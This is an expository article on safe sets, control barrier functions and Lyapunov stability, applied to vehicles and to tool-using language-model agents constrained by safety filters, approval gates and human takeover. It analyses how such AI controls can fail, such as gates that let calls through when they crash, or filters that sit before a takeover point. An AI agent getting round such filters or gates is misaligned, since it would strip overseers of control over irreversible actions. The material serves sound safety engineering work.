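# Safe sets, stability and human override in the control of AI agents

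## Systems, safe sets and human gates

Set invariance is a branch of control theory concerned with whether a system that starts in an acceptable state stays in one. A set of states is *forward invariant* if no trajectory that starts in the set ever leaves it. Engineers use the idea to prove that a robot will not run into a wall or that an aircraft will not fly into the ground, and such a proof also covers situations that were never tested. The study goes back to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a set to be invariant (Yu, *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*). Researchers have recently applied the same definitions to language-model agents, which send email, move money and edit files. A person often has some control over such an agent's actions, and the point in the control loop where that person can intervene affects what researchers can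 prove about the whole system.

### States, actions and the closed loop

The *state* x of a system is the list of variables that, together with future inputs, determine how the system evolves. For a car on a straight road with an obstacle ahead, distance and speed are enough. Distance alone is not: two cars 30 m from the same wall have different futures if one of them is parked. The *action* u is the input that the controller chooses, within the limits of the brakes, motors or permissions it has. The *disturbance* w is an input that neither the controller nor a human supervisor chooses, such as a gust of wind or another driver's decision, and engineers have to state a range for it before they can prove anything. In continuous time the model is

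ẋ = f(x, u, w),

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, adds some technical conditions on f (continuity, and a limit on how sharply it can vary with the state) so that each starting state and each choice of inputs give exactly one trajectory. In discrete steps the model becomes

x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k, w_k),

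with k counting the steps. For a robot the step is usually the update period of its computer, and F is an approximation of the underlying motion. For a software agent the step is more natural, since one executed call is one step.

The *planner* is whatever proposes the next action. It may be a few lines of control code, a neural network or a language model. The planner and the system form a *closed loop* when they are connected so that each new state determines the next action and each action changes the state. Forward invariance is a property of that loop. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the term has no meaning for a system without a controller, and that replacing the controller can change whether a set is forward invariant.

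### Acceptable now, and acceptable from now on

Take a vehicle at distance d from a fixed obstacle, moving towards it at speed v. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², so

ḋ = −v, v̇ = u, with −5 ≤ u ≤ 2.

The brakes can stop the vehicle but not push it backwards, so v never falls below zero. There is no disturbance yet.

The *constraint set* contains the states that are acceptable at this moment. Here, those are the states with d ≥ 0, meaning the vehicle has not hit anything. In general, engineers define the set as the states that satisfy every inequality in a list. For two aircraft in formation, Hobbs and colleagues require only that the aircraft be at least 30 m apart.

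Now put the vehicle 10 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It satisfies the constraint, and it is going to crash. Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10, which at 20 m/s is 40 m. At 10 m/s it is 10 m, and at 30 m/s it is 90 m. The states from which the vehicle can still stop in time are therefore

d ≥ v²/10,

and this is a *safe set*, a subset of the constraint set from which the system can remain acceptable for all later time. Derajić works through the same example with a general braking limit and calls the states in the gap inevitable collision states. They are collision-free on any map, and no available action avoids the collision.

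The safe set, unlike the constraint set, has *controlled invariance*, which means that from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system in it. For the vehicle, full braking is always such an action. Suppose the vehicle is on the edge of the set, 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and brakes fully. Because its speed falls at 5 m/s², the remaining braking distance shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the obstacle, v metres per second. The two stay equal, and the vehicle stops just as the distance reaches zero. From anywhere further inside the set, full braking leaves room to spare.

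Controlled invariance requires only that a suitable action exist, not that the planner choose it. Suppose the vehicle starts 50 m away at 20 m/s, which is inside the safe set with 10 m to spare, and the planner accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second. The vehicle is now 29 m away at 22 m/s and needs 48.4 m to stop. Full braking from this point ends in an impact at about 14 m/s, even though the distance reading still looks comfortable. Under this planner, the set d ≥ v²/10 is therefore not forward invariant, although it is controlled invariant. To prove safety, a designer must either show that the planner always picks a suitable action or add something to the loop that enforces one.

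One constraint set can contain many safe sets. If a cautious controller never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², it can keep the vehicle safe from states where d ≥ v²/5, which means at least 80 m at 20 m/s. This safe set is valid, but it needlessly excludes states from which harder braking would work. The largest safe set is called the *maximal safe set*, or viability kernel. For this vehicle it is d ≥ v²/10, which can be derived by hand because there are only two variables.

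The vocabulary is not uniform across the literature, which can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Yu's textbook chapter, for instance, applies the term "safe set" to the positions in which the tip of a robot arm is outside an obstacle. In the terms used here that is a constraint set. It becomes a safe set only if the arm can always stop or turn away before contact. (Yu does add that the defining function may include velocity, which is how one would repair it.)

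### The language model as controller

A language-model agent acts by issuing *tool calls*, structured requests such as "transfer this amount to this account" that the surrounding program executes. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) treat the model as a feedback controller and the software around it as the controlled system. They give two reasons why this loop is awkward for classical methods. First, nobody can take back a wired payment or restore a deleted database, so the protection has to act before the call runs. Second, the model is opaque and its operators replace it within months, so a proof about one model is soon out of date. A guarantee outside the model is therefore attractive. Hobbs and colleagues had already argued, for aircraft and robots, that if a separate component enforces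 safety, engineers need not verify that component again when the main controller changes or grows more complex. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, also places the formal guarantee in a fast, certified filter beside the model, even for a future model that works close to the actuators. The hard part is modeling the surrounding software, because nobody has an equation for everything a file system or a shopping site may do in response to a call. Baheri and Wei therefore estimate the responses from logs.

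For some narrow quantities, though, the equation is plain arithmetic. Consider a payment agent with a cap of $10,000 on its total spending and a limit of $500 per call. Let s be the amount it has sent so far and a the amount of the next payment. Then

s_{k+1} = s_k + a_k, with 0 ≤ a_k ≤ 500,

and the constraint set is s ≤ 10,000. Twenty payments of full size reach the cap exactly.

Here the safe set is the same as the constraint set, because at any total up to $10,000 the agent can send nothing and the total stays where it is. A vehicle at 20 m/s, by contrast, keeps moving when its controller does nothing. Invariance still depends on the planner, because at $9,700 one call for $500 breaks the cap. Checking that s + a ≤ 10,000 before each call prevents this, and the check can block a call only once the total has passed $9,500.

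A small change can make the two sets unequal. Suppose the agent has signed up for a service that it cannot cancel and that will charge $300 against the same cap at the end of the month. With $9,800 spent, the agent is within its cap but certain to exceed it. The safe set has shrunk to s ≤ 9,700, and the state now has to include the pending charge, because the running total no longer determines what can happen next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a similar example, an email and payments assistant with a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The check is the same sum, but the state needs a separate counter for every recipient and day, and a clock that the agent cannot tamper with.

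The choice of constraint matters at least as much as the check, since a $400 payment to a swindler satisfies the cap. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by consequences, so a shopping assistant fails if the user's bank balance drops below the monthly cost of living, whatever text the agent produced. This constraint is closer to what the user cares about than a filter on words, but it also has to account for debits that the agent does not control, which act as disturbances.

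### Gates, and where a person enters

A *gate* is a discrete decision point that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action. The check on the payment total is a gate, and so is the mechanism in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which inspects the tool's name, its arguments and the current contents of a database without using a language model. A rejected call never runs, and the agent receives a message with the reason so it can plan again. If the gate's own code crashes, the original call goes through. This default is meant to keep software faults from blocking legitimate work, but an invariance proof for the payment cap would need the gate to block the call instead, because a single unchecked payment could exceed the cap.

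A gate can stop only the actions that pass through it. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a trapped-ion laboratory in which a language model writes the control scripts. The agent has no direct connection to the hardware, and every call passes through a proxy that forwards only approved calls. A component like this proxy, which passes safe actions and replaces or blocks the others, is called a *safety filter*.

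People can act on the same path. They can approve an action beforehand, interrupt a system that is already acting, or take over and choose the actions themselves:

```
             human agrees        human intervenes    disturbance
                   |                     |                |
                   v                     v                v
planner --> [approval gate] --> [stop or takeover] --> system --> state
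   ^                                                                |
   +----------------------------------------------------------------+
```

An *approval gate* blocks every action until a human agrees to it, so nothing goes through if the human is silent or absent. The box to its right lets every action through in that case, because it stops an action only if a human intervenes.

Commercial agents combine these controls. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the product requests permission before "actions of consequence", and the user can interrupt it, stop it or take over its browser at any point. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page explains that when a site requires a login, the agent pauses and prompts the user to take over the browser, which keeps the password out of the chat. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists checking out a shopping cart among the steps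 that need the user's input, and describes a "watch mode" that requires the user's oversight during sensitive tasks.

A change of settings can shift the balance between the controls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default for approval before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the end of that default on several subscription plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, which summarises a study by Anthropic, reports that experienced users were already approving fewer individual steps and interrupting more often.

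These controls affect the two running examples very differently. While the payment agent waits for approval, its total does not change, so waiting is safe unless some other charge is pending. The vehicle travels 20 m for every second it waits. If a person interrupts the payment agent at $9,000, that money is already spent, but the cap holds. Interrupting the vehicle helps only if it is still in the safe set. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, even an immediate and perfect full brake ends in a collision at 10 m/s, and handing the wheel to an expert at that moment would not prevent it. Baheri and Wei include an action, HALT, that gives control to a human and ends the task, and they assume that it always leads to a safe state. That assumption is reasonable for their file system but would be false for the vehicle. Pandya and colleagues make the same objection to guardrails that only refuse,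 because an agent that refuses to steer as a car approaches an obstacle at speed can cause the accident by its inaction.

Takeover also replaces the planner with a person, so a proof that relied on the planner's behaviour no longer applies. The guarantee can still hold if a safety filter sits between the person and the system, because the filter does not depend on who proposed the action. The payment check therefore keeps a user who has taken over within the cap only if it comes after the takeover point.

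One system already used in aviation places the filter after the human. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters monitors the pilot's flying, and rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft's projected recovery path would hit the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 it recovered the jet of a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Its requirements still let the pilot interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off, so any guarantee it offers holds only while the pilot leaves it on. They also rank doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions.

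## Testing whether a system stays inside a set

To prove that a set is forward invariant, a designer has to show that none of infinitely many possible trajectories leaves it. Nagumo's theorem reduces this task to a check along the set's boundary. In continuous time the state cannot jump, so a trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave. If the velocity at every boundary point is directed into the set or along the boundary, the trajectory apparently cannot cross. The check needs only the velocity ẋ, which the model gives directly, so the designer doesn't have to solve the equations of motion.

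### The condition at the boundary

Mitio Nagumo, of the Imperial University of Osaka, published the theorem in German in 1942. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, provide an English version. Suppose that the planner is already connected and there is no disturbance, so the closed loop has the form ẋ = f(x). From a boundary point x of a set S, take a short straight step along the velocity, to x + εf(x). Nagumo's condition is that the distance from the end of this step to S must be negligible compared with the step itself:

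dist(x + εf(x), S)/ε → 0 as ε → 0.

The directions that satisfy this condition form the *tangent cone* of S at x. The definition needs a limit because a straight step in a tangent direction can end slightly outside the set. For example, suppose a point moves around the edge of a disc of radius 1 at unit speed. A straight step along its velocity for time ε ends about ε²/2 outside the disc. Dividing by ε gives about ε/2, which tends to zero as ε does, so the direction counts as tangent. If the velocity tilts outwards, the distance outside the disc is roughly proportional to ε, so the ratio does not tend to zero and the condition fails.

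Engineers usually describe the set by a function h that is nonnegative exactly on it. The condition then becomes

ḣ(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes along the trajectory. For the vehicle with brakes of 5 m/s², take h = d − v²/10, the distance left over after a full stop. Since ḋ = −v and v̇ = u,

ḣ = −v − (v/5)u = −v(1 + u/5).

If the vehicle is moving, this is nonnegative only when u ≤ −5, so a planner passes the test only if it brakes fully at every point on the edge.

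The boundary check can mislead in two ways. First, an equation may have more than one solution from the same starting point. For ẋ = √|x| and the set x ≤ 0, the velocity at the boundary point x = 0 is zero, so it does not point out of the set and the condition holds. One solution from there stays at x = 0 for all time. Another is x = t²/4, because its derivative t/2 equals √(t²/4), and this solution leaves the set immediately. The equation does not determine which solution the system follows.

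Nagumo's tangency theorem guarantees only that, from each point of the set, at least one solution stays in it for a while. To conclude that every solution stays, his paper also requires that the velocity at a point outside the set differ from the velocity at the nearest point inside by at most a constant K times the distance between them. For √|x| this would mean √x ≤ Kx for all small positive x, which no constant K can satisfy. An equation of the same type describes a vehicle that brakes fully along the edge of its safe set, where v = √(10d) and the distance therefore obeys ḋ = −√(10d). The problem does not arise when the state includes speed as well as distance, because full braking is then a constant deceleration.

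A badly chosen h can also make the test pass when the system leaves the set. *Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, discusses the system ẋ = −1 with h = x³. The set is x ≥ 0, and the system leaves it at constant speed. Yet ḣ = −3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the inequality holds on the boundary. The slope of x³ is zero there, so ḣ is zero whichever way the system moves. The usual statement of the theorem excludes this case by requiring the gradient of h to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary. With h = x, which describes the same set, ḣ = −1 and the test fails, as it should.

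Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time. This is a more basic limitation for software agents, because a system that moves in steps can get from the interior of the set to the outside without ever occupying a boundary state. The payment agent does this when a $500 call takes its total from $9,700 to $10,200, which is over its cap. Any test for such a system therefore has to cover the interior of the set as well as the boundary.

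### From barrier certificates to control barrier functions

In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced *barrier certificates*, a way to prove safety by checking more than the edge of the set. They wanted to verify hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. In the version presented in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the designer looks for a function B that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If B never increases along any trajectory, no trajectory can lead from a starting state to an unsafe one.

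The requirement is too strict for a system meant to do useful work. With B = −h, it becomes ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, so the margin h may never shrink. For the vehicle, that means u ≤ −5 whenever it is moving, so it would have to brake as hard with a kilometre of clear road ahead as it would at the edge of its safe set.

Ames and his co-authors relaxed the condition in work that began in 2014. Their version is

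ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h, with time in seconds. Deep inside the set h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. A function h is a *control barrier function* if at every state some available action satisfies the inequality.

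For α(h) = h the proof takes a few lines. Multiply h by e^t and differentiate:

d/dt (h e^t) = (ḣ + h)e^t ≥ 0.

So h e^t never decreases, and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t).

If h starts positive, it stays positive. The right-hand side is the solution of the scalar equation ẇ = −w with w(0) = h(0). Mathematicians call this kind of argument a comparison. It shows that the system's margin never falls below the solution of a one-variable equation, however many variables the system has.

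For other choices of α, suppose h dropped from zero to a negative value. On the way down α(h) would be negative, so the inequality would force ḣ to be positive. But h cannot rise while it falls. This argument uses the inequality at states just outside the set, which is easy to overlook. Konda and colleagues return to ẋ = −1 and h = x³ to show why this matters. With α(h) = 3h^(2/3) for h ≥ 0, the inequality holds at every state in the set, but the system still leaves. With α(h) = h, the exponential bound keeps the system in the set as long as it starts strictly inside.

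Ames and colleagues also give a converse. If the set is closed and bounded, the gradient of h is nonzero on its boundary, and some controller keeps the system inside, then h satisfies the barrier condition on the set for some α. So under these assumptions the condition is no stricter than invariance. The choice of α only affects how the system may approach the boundary.

### The discrete form

The same idea works for steps. Over a short time Δt, the condition ḣ ≥ −ch with a constant c allows h to fall by at most cΔt times its current value. Writing γ for cΔt gives

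h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

After k steps the margin is at least (1 − γ)^k times the initial margin, so it cannot become negative. Since the condition applies to the state after each step, a jump across the boundary also violates it.

For the payment agent, let h = 10,000 − s, where s is the total spent. A payment a lowers h by a, so the condition is a ≤ γ(10,000 − s). With γ = 1, this is the agent's existing check on the running total. With γ = 0.1, each payment can use at most a tenth of the remaining budget, so the limit is $30 once the agent has spent $9,700. Both values keep the total within the cap, but the smaller one might appeal to an operator who wants to limit the damage a confused agent can do per call. Approaching the limit gradually is more valuable for a vehicle, which would otherwise drive normally up to the edge of the safe set and then brake as hard as possible.

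### The smallest safe change

A designer can enforce the inequality without knowing anything about how the planner works. In many mechanical systems the action enters the equations of motion linearly, and ḣ then has the form

ḣ = a(x) + b(x)u.

The barrier condition becomes a + bu ≥ −α(h), a linear inequality in u once the filter has measured the state. If the planner proposes an action u_p, the safety filter chooses the admissible action closest to it:

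minimize |u − u_p|² subject to a + bu ≥ −α(h).

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that a computer can solve many times per second. When there is only this one inequality and no limit on u, the answer has a formula. Let r = a + bu_p + α(h). If r ≥ 0, the proposed action is already admissible and the filter passes it unchanged. If r < 0, the filter has to raise ḣ by |r|. Moving u in the direction of b raises ḣ fastest, so the smallest correction is

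u = u_p + b|r|/|b|².

Engineers often add other goals to the same program. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames et al., 2016) describes a version for adaptive cruise control in which the target speed is a soft constraint, which the optimizer may violate with a penalty, and the following distance is a hard constraint. When the two conflict, the vehicle slows down. The paper also applies the approach to lane keeping.

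The closest admissible action is not always a good substitute for the one an agent proposed. When the payment agent's total is $9,700, the closest admissible action to a $500 payment is a $300 payment, which respects the cap but leaves the supplier's $500 invoice partly unpaid. Blocking the call and telling the agent why changes the dollar amount more, but is almost certainly better. For tool calls with no numerical argument, such as deleting a file, the distance between actions may not be meaningful.

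### Choosing h for the vehicle

The constraint is d ≥ 0, so the obvious candidate is h = d. Its derivative is ḣ = −v, which does not contain u. With α(h) = h the condition is v ≤ d, so the filter cannot change whether it holds at this instant by adjusting u. At v = 20 m/s and d = 25 m, the condition holds for every action, including acceleration, although the vehicle needs 40 m to stop.

Ames and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to build h from an evasive manoeuvre. The designer picks a controller that should keep the system acceptable, such as full braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin that would occur if this controller took over at x and stayed in control. For the vehicle, the margin is the distance to the obstacle. Full braking takes v²/10 metres, so the smallest distance is d − v²/10, the h used above. Because h now depends on speed, u appears in the derivative of h.

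With α(h) = h, the condition −v(1 + u/5) ≥ −h becomes, for a moving vehicle,

u ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

The following table gives this limit at 20 m/s and the limit for α(h) = 5h, which lets the margin shrink five times as fast.

| Distance d (m) | h (m) | Limit on u, α(h) = h (m/s²) | Limit on u, α(h) = 5h (m/s²) | Result with α(h) = h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 7.5 | 57.5 | planner is free, since the engine manages only 2 |
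| 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | no acceleration |
| 44 | 4 | −4 | 0 | braking at 4 or more |
| 40 | 0 | −5 | −5 | full braking |
| 30 | −10 | −7.5 | −17.5 | no admissible action |

The formula from the quadratic program gives the same numbers. If the planner asks for u = 2 at 44 m, then a = −20, b = −4 and r = −20 − 8 + 4 = −24, so the corrected action is 2 − 4 × 24/16 = −4.

Both choices of α keep the vehicle in the same safe set. When the planner commands full acceleration, the filter starts to restrict it at 68 m with α(h) = h. With α(h) = 5h, the filter starts at 45.6 m and then requires much more abrupt braking. The choice depends on comfort and on how much the designer trusts the model, since a later intervention leaves less room for error.

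The other remedy keeps h = d and differentiates twice. Let p and q be positive constants and define ν = pd − v. If ν stays nonnegative, then ḋ = −v ≥ −pd, and the comparison argument shows that d stays nonnegative too. The action appears in the derivative of ν, so the filter can enforce ν̇ ≥ −qν, which works out as

u ≤ pqd − (p + q)v.

Ames and colleagues use this construction for a simulated two-legged robot that has to place its feet on stepping stones, where the constraint concerns the position of the foot and the motors control its acceleration. The construction is convenient because the designer does not need to work out a stopping distance, but the formula does not account for the strength of the brakes. With p = q = 1, the limit for the vehicle at 44 m and 20 m/s is u ≤ 4, so the planner may accelerate at up to 4 m/s² even though the vehicle needs 40 m to stop. At 30 m and the same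 speed, the filter requires braking at 10 m/s², twice what the vehicle's brakes can deliver. Setting p = q = 0.25 keeps the required braking within 5 m/s² at speeds up to 20 m/s, but the vehicle must then stay at least 80 m away at 20 m/s, twice its stopping distance.

### What the proof assumes about the filter

The comparison argument applies to a trajectory of the closed loop, including the filter, so that loop needs a well-defined solution. It may not have one if the filter's output changes abruptly as the state changes. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the output varies smoothly enough for solutions to exist and be unique. Konda and colleagues prove that the output is continuous if, at every state, some action satisfies all the inequalities with some margin.

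The vehicle meets this assumption inside its safe set but not on the edge, where full braking is the only admissible action for a moving vehicle. But the exponential bound means that a filtered vehicle that starts inside the set cannot reach the edge in finite time. A vehicle parked with its bumper against the obstacle is an exception. Because v = 0, ḣ = 0 for every u, so the planner can accelerate without violating the inequality. A designer can fix this by subtracting a metre from h.

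The proof also assumes that the filter updates continuously, but real filters run on computers with a fixed update period. Suppose the period is one second and the vehicle is 68 m away at 20 m/s. Then h = 28 and the limit is exactly u ≤ 2, so the filter allows full acceleration. One second later the vehicle is 47 m away at 22 m/s and needs 48.4 m to stop. It has left the safe set even though it satisfied the inequality when checked. Even with full braking, it now hits the obstacle at about 3.7 m/s. One second is a long update period for a vehicle, and a shorter period reduces the error. The discrete condition eliminates the error for this model because it tests the predicted state at the end of the period.

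### When no action is admissible

The quadratic program should also include the actuator limits. For the vehicle these are −5 ≤ u ≤ 2, and the program has a solution only if some action in this range satisfies the barrier inequality. With h = d − v²/10, such an action exists everywhere in the safe set, because full braking gives ḣ = 0. Outside the safe set, no action in the range satisfies the inequality. At 30 m and 20 m/s, for example, the inequality requires u ≤ −7.5, but the brakes can deliver only −5, so the solver reports that the problem is infeasible.

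The designer has to decide in advance what the filter does when the solver fails. Passing the planner's action through would be dangerous, since failures occur when the vehicle is already in trouble. A better design brakes fully, or lets the optimizer violate the inequality at a high penalty, which here leads to the same action. Either way the impact is slower, but the invariance proof no longer applies.

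Infeasibility can also arrive too late to serve as a warning. Suppose the designer measured the brakes on a dry road, where they achieved 10 m/s², and therefore used h = d − v²/20. The filter then requires u ≤ 10(h/v − 1). On a wet road the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², so a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. At 40 m the filter still allows the vehicle to hold its speed. At 30 m it requires braking at exactly 5 m/s², which the brakes can provide, so the program is still feasible even though the collision has been unavoidable for the past 10 m. The program becomes infeasible only below 30 m. Feasibility at one instant is therefore no evidence of safety unless the designer has shown that the program will remain feasible, which depends on using the real limits to construct h.

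Constraints can conflict even when each can be satisfied alone. If a lorry is following so closely that the vehicle must not brake harder than 3 m/s², but an obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 4 m/s², the vehicle can satisfy either constraint but not both. Checking two barrier functions separately therefore does not show that the vehicle can meet both conditions at once.

Wabersich and colleagues illustrate the role of actuator limits with a simulated inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod with a motor at its base. The constraints let it lean up to 0.3 radians. At that angle gravity exerts a torque of about 5.9 newton-metres, but the motor can supply only 3, so the constraint set includes states from which the pendulum is bound to fall further. They chose an elliptical safe set inside the constraints and a matching barrier function, then fed the filter a torque command that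 swung between the two extremes for six seconds. The filter kept the pendulum within its limits and avoided the rapid back-and-forth corrections they saw when a filter intervened only at the boundary. But its safe set was notably smaller than the maximal safe set, which they computed numerically, so the filter ruled out states that the motor could have handled.

Engineers can find h by hand for a pendulum or a single vehicle. For larger systems, they search by computer among polynomials of a fixed degree, or train a neural network to represent h. As of 2023, Wabersich and colleagues still considered it an open research question how to find barrier functions by a principled general method, especially when inputs are limited.

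## Lyapunov stability and returning to the safe set

An invariance proof covers only trajectories that start in the set. A system can still end up outside it because the model was slightly wrong, a sensor misread the distance, or too much time passed between two updates of the filter. Stability theory deals with what happens next. Its central method comes from the doctoral thesis that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defended in 1892. The method is simplest for a single resting state but extends to whole sets.

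### Stability of a single state

An *equilibrium* is a state at which the closed loop has zero velocity, so a system placed there stays there. We choose coordinates so that it lies at x = 0. The equilibrium is *stable* if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within distance δ of it stays within distance ε of it at all later times. It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, all trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Its *region of attraction* is the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to it.

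Lyapunov's method proves these properties without solving the equations of motion. The designer looks for a function V, similar to an energy, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else in some region around it. The conclusion depends on how V changes along trajectories in that region:

- If V̇ ≤ 0, the equilibrium is stable.
- If V̇ < 0 everywhere except at the equilibrium, it is asymptotically stable.
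- If V̇ ≤ −cV for some constant c > 0, then V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−ct), by the same comparison argument that works for barrier functions.

To conclude that trajectories converge from every starting point, the designer also needs V to grow without bound as the state moves away from the equilibrium. Otherwise a trajectory could go to infinity while V decreased.

The states with V ≤ ρ, for a fixed number ρ, form a *sublevel set* of V. If the set is bounded and V̇ ≤ 0 on it, it is forward invariant, because a trajectory could leave only if V rose above ρ. One Lyapunov function therefore gives a family of nested invariant sets, one for each such ρ. A barrier function has to make only one set invariant, so it can let a vehicle approach an obstacle.

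Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, illustrates the region of attraction with the system ẋ = −x + x³. For V = x²/2,

V̇ = −x² + x⁴,

which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. Every trajectory that starts strictly between −1 and 1 therefore converges to zero. The estimate is exact, since the velocity is zero at x = ±1 and points away from the origin beyond them.

### Staying without settling

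Invariance does not imply convergence, as a pendulum without friction shows. Let θ be its angle from the hanging position, ω its angular speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and b the friction. For a unit mass on a rod of unit length, the energy is

V = ω²/2 + g(1 − cos θ), and V̇ = −bω².

If b = 0, the energy never changes, so the pendulum swings to the same height forever. Each sublevel set is forward invariant, and the hanging position is stable, but the pendulum never comes to rest there. A software agent that alternates endlessly between two acceptable versions of a file has the same defect.

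With friction, the pendulum settles, but V̇ is still zero at the top of each swing, where ω = 0, so Lyapunov's strict condition fails. Tedrake handles this case with LaSalle's theorem, by which bounded trajectories converge to the largest invariant set on which V̇ = 0. The pendulum cannot remain at the top of an ordinary swing, so this set contains only its equilibria.

Invariance does not imply stability either. In Tedrake's system, the set from −1 to 1, including the endpoints, is forward invariant. But if a disturbance moves the state to 1.01, the state moves away from the set at a speed of about 0.02 and keeps accelerating. The invariance proof is still correct, but it does not apply to a state even one per cent beyond the boundary.

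### Stability of a set

The definitions carry over to a set if distance to the set replaces distance to the equilibrium. Xu and colleagues obtain the Lyapunov function directly from the barrier function:

V = max(0, −h).

This is zero throughout the safe set and positive outside it. Suppose the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −ch also holds outside the set. There V = −h, so

V̇ = −ḣ ≤ ch = −cV.

If the state starts outside the safe set, the violation therefore shrinks towards zero at least exponentially. With c = 1 per second, less than 5 per cent of it remains after three seconds. The same inequality makes the set invariant, so a state that starts inside it stays inside.

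The result holds only where the inequality does. Xu and colleagues require the inequality to hold on an open region containing the safe set. They also require either that the set be closed and bounded or that solutions exist for all time. The set from −1 to 1 fails the first requirement. With h = 1 − x², the derivative is ḣ = 2x²h, which satisfies the barrier condition inside the set but has the wrong sign outside it. By contrast, every state between 0.9 and 1 drifts back into the smaller set from −0.9 to 0.9.

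Definitions of a control barrier function differ on where the barrier inequality must hold. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) requires it at every state, and so gets stability as well as invariance. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, require it only inside the set, which is enough for the invariance they need. Knowing that a system has a barrier function is therefore not enough to tell whether it can return to the safe set after leaving it. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) extends the stability result to constraints that the action affects only after repeated differentiation, such as a limit on position when the motors control acceleration.

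Stability also limits the effect of small modelling errors. Xu and colleagues show that the safe set remains asymptotically stable under a disturbance that is small enough and fades to zero as the state approaches the set. If a small disturbance persists, the system converges to a somewhat larger set. For example, if the disturbance adds at most k to the rate of change of the violation V, so that V̇ ≤ −cV + k, then V eventually falls to about k/c or less.

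### What recovery costs

The vehicle with 5 m/s² brakes cannot return to its maximal safe set, d ≥ v²/10, from outside it. At 30 m and 20 m/s, h = −10, so V = 10. Full braking gives ḣ = 0, so V stays at 10 until the vehicle hits the obstacle. No other choice of h would help, because any state from which the vehicle could return to the maximal safe set without a collision already belongs to that set by definition.

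Recovery without harm therefore requires a smaller safe set. One such set is the cautious one, d ≥ v²/5, which assumes braking at 2.5 m/s² and has the barrier function h = d − v²/5. At 60 m and 20 m/s, the vehicle is outside this set, with h = −20. Full braking now gives ḣ = v = 20, exactly what the barrier condition requires for c = 1. The vehicle re-enters the set after about 1.2 seconds, 40 m from the obstacle and travelling at 14 m/s. The disadvantage is that in normal driving at 20 m/s it has to stay 80 m away, even though it could stop in 40 m.

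In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) make this exchange systematically for discrete-time linear systems. They begin with a convex set in which a controller can keep the system despite an artificial disturbance, and shrink it by a factor ν < 1 to get the safe set. Their barrier function is h = 1 − γ, where γ is the factor that scales the safe set so that its edge passes through the current state. It equals 1 at the origin and 0 on the edge of the safe set, and is negative outside.

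Shrinking the set makes recovery possible because the controller has enough authority in the larger set to counter the artificial disturbance. Without that disturbance, it can use the same authority to move the state inwards. If ν is chosen to match the disturbance, then from any state in the larger set, some action takes the system into the smaller one in a single step, though the filter can require a more gradual return. The paper proves that the safe set is forward invariant and that every trajectory starting in the larger set converges to it.

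The recovery test used a simulated chain of five inverted pendulums with ten state variables and ν = 0.9. The filter required any violation to shrink by at least 30 per cent per step of 0.1 seconds. The system started outside the safe set and consistently returned to it while receiving random commands. In ten dimensions, a factor of 0.9 leaves only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the larger set's volume. A larger artificial disturbance permits a smaller ν, which widens the recovery zone but further shrinks the normal operating range. The filter was also run on an electric motor, but the motor's current controller kept the state inside the safe set throughout, so the evidence for recovery comes from simulation.

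Both of their sets lie within the constraint set, so the system they bring back has used up a buffer but has not yet done anything unacceptable.

### Stopping short of the goal

Most systems also have a task, such as reaching a destination. Engineers can describe the task with a second Lyapunov function that measures distance from the goal, and put both conditions into one quadratic program. As in the cruise-control example from *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, safety is a hard constraint and progress is a soft one, so the controller sacrifices progress when the two conflict. For a car this only means driving more slowly, but a robot with an obstacle between it and its goal may never arrive.

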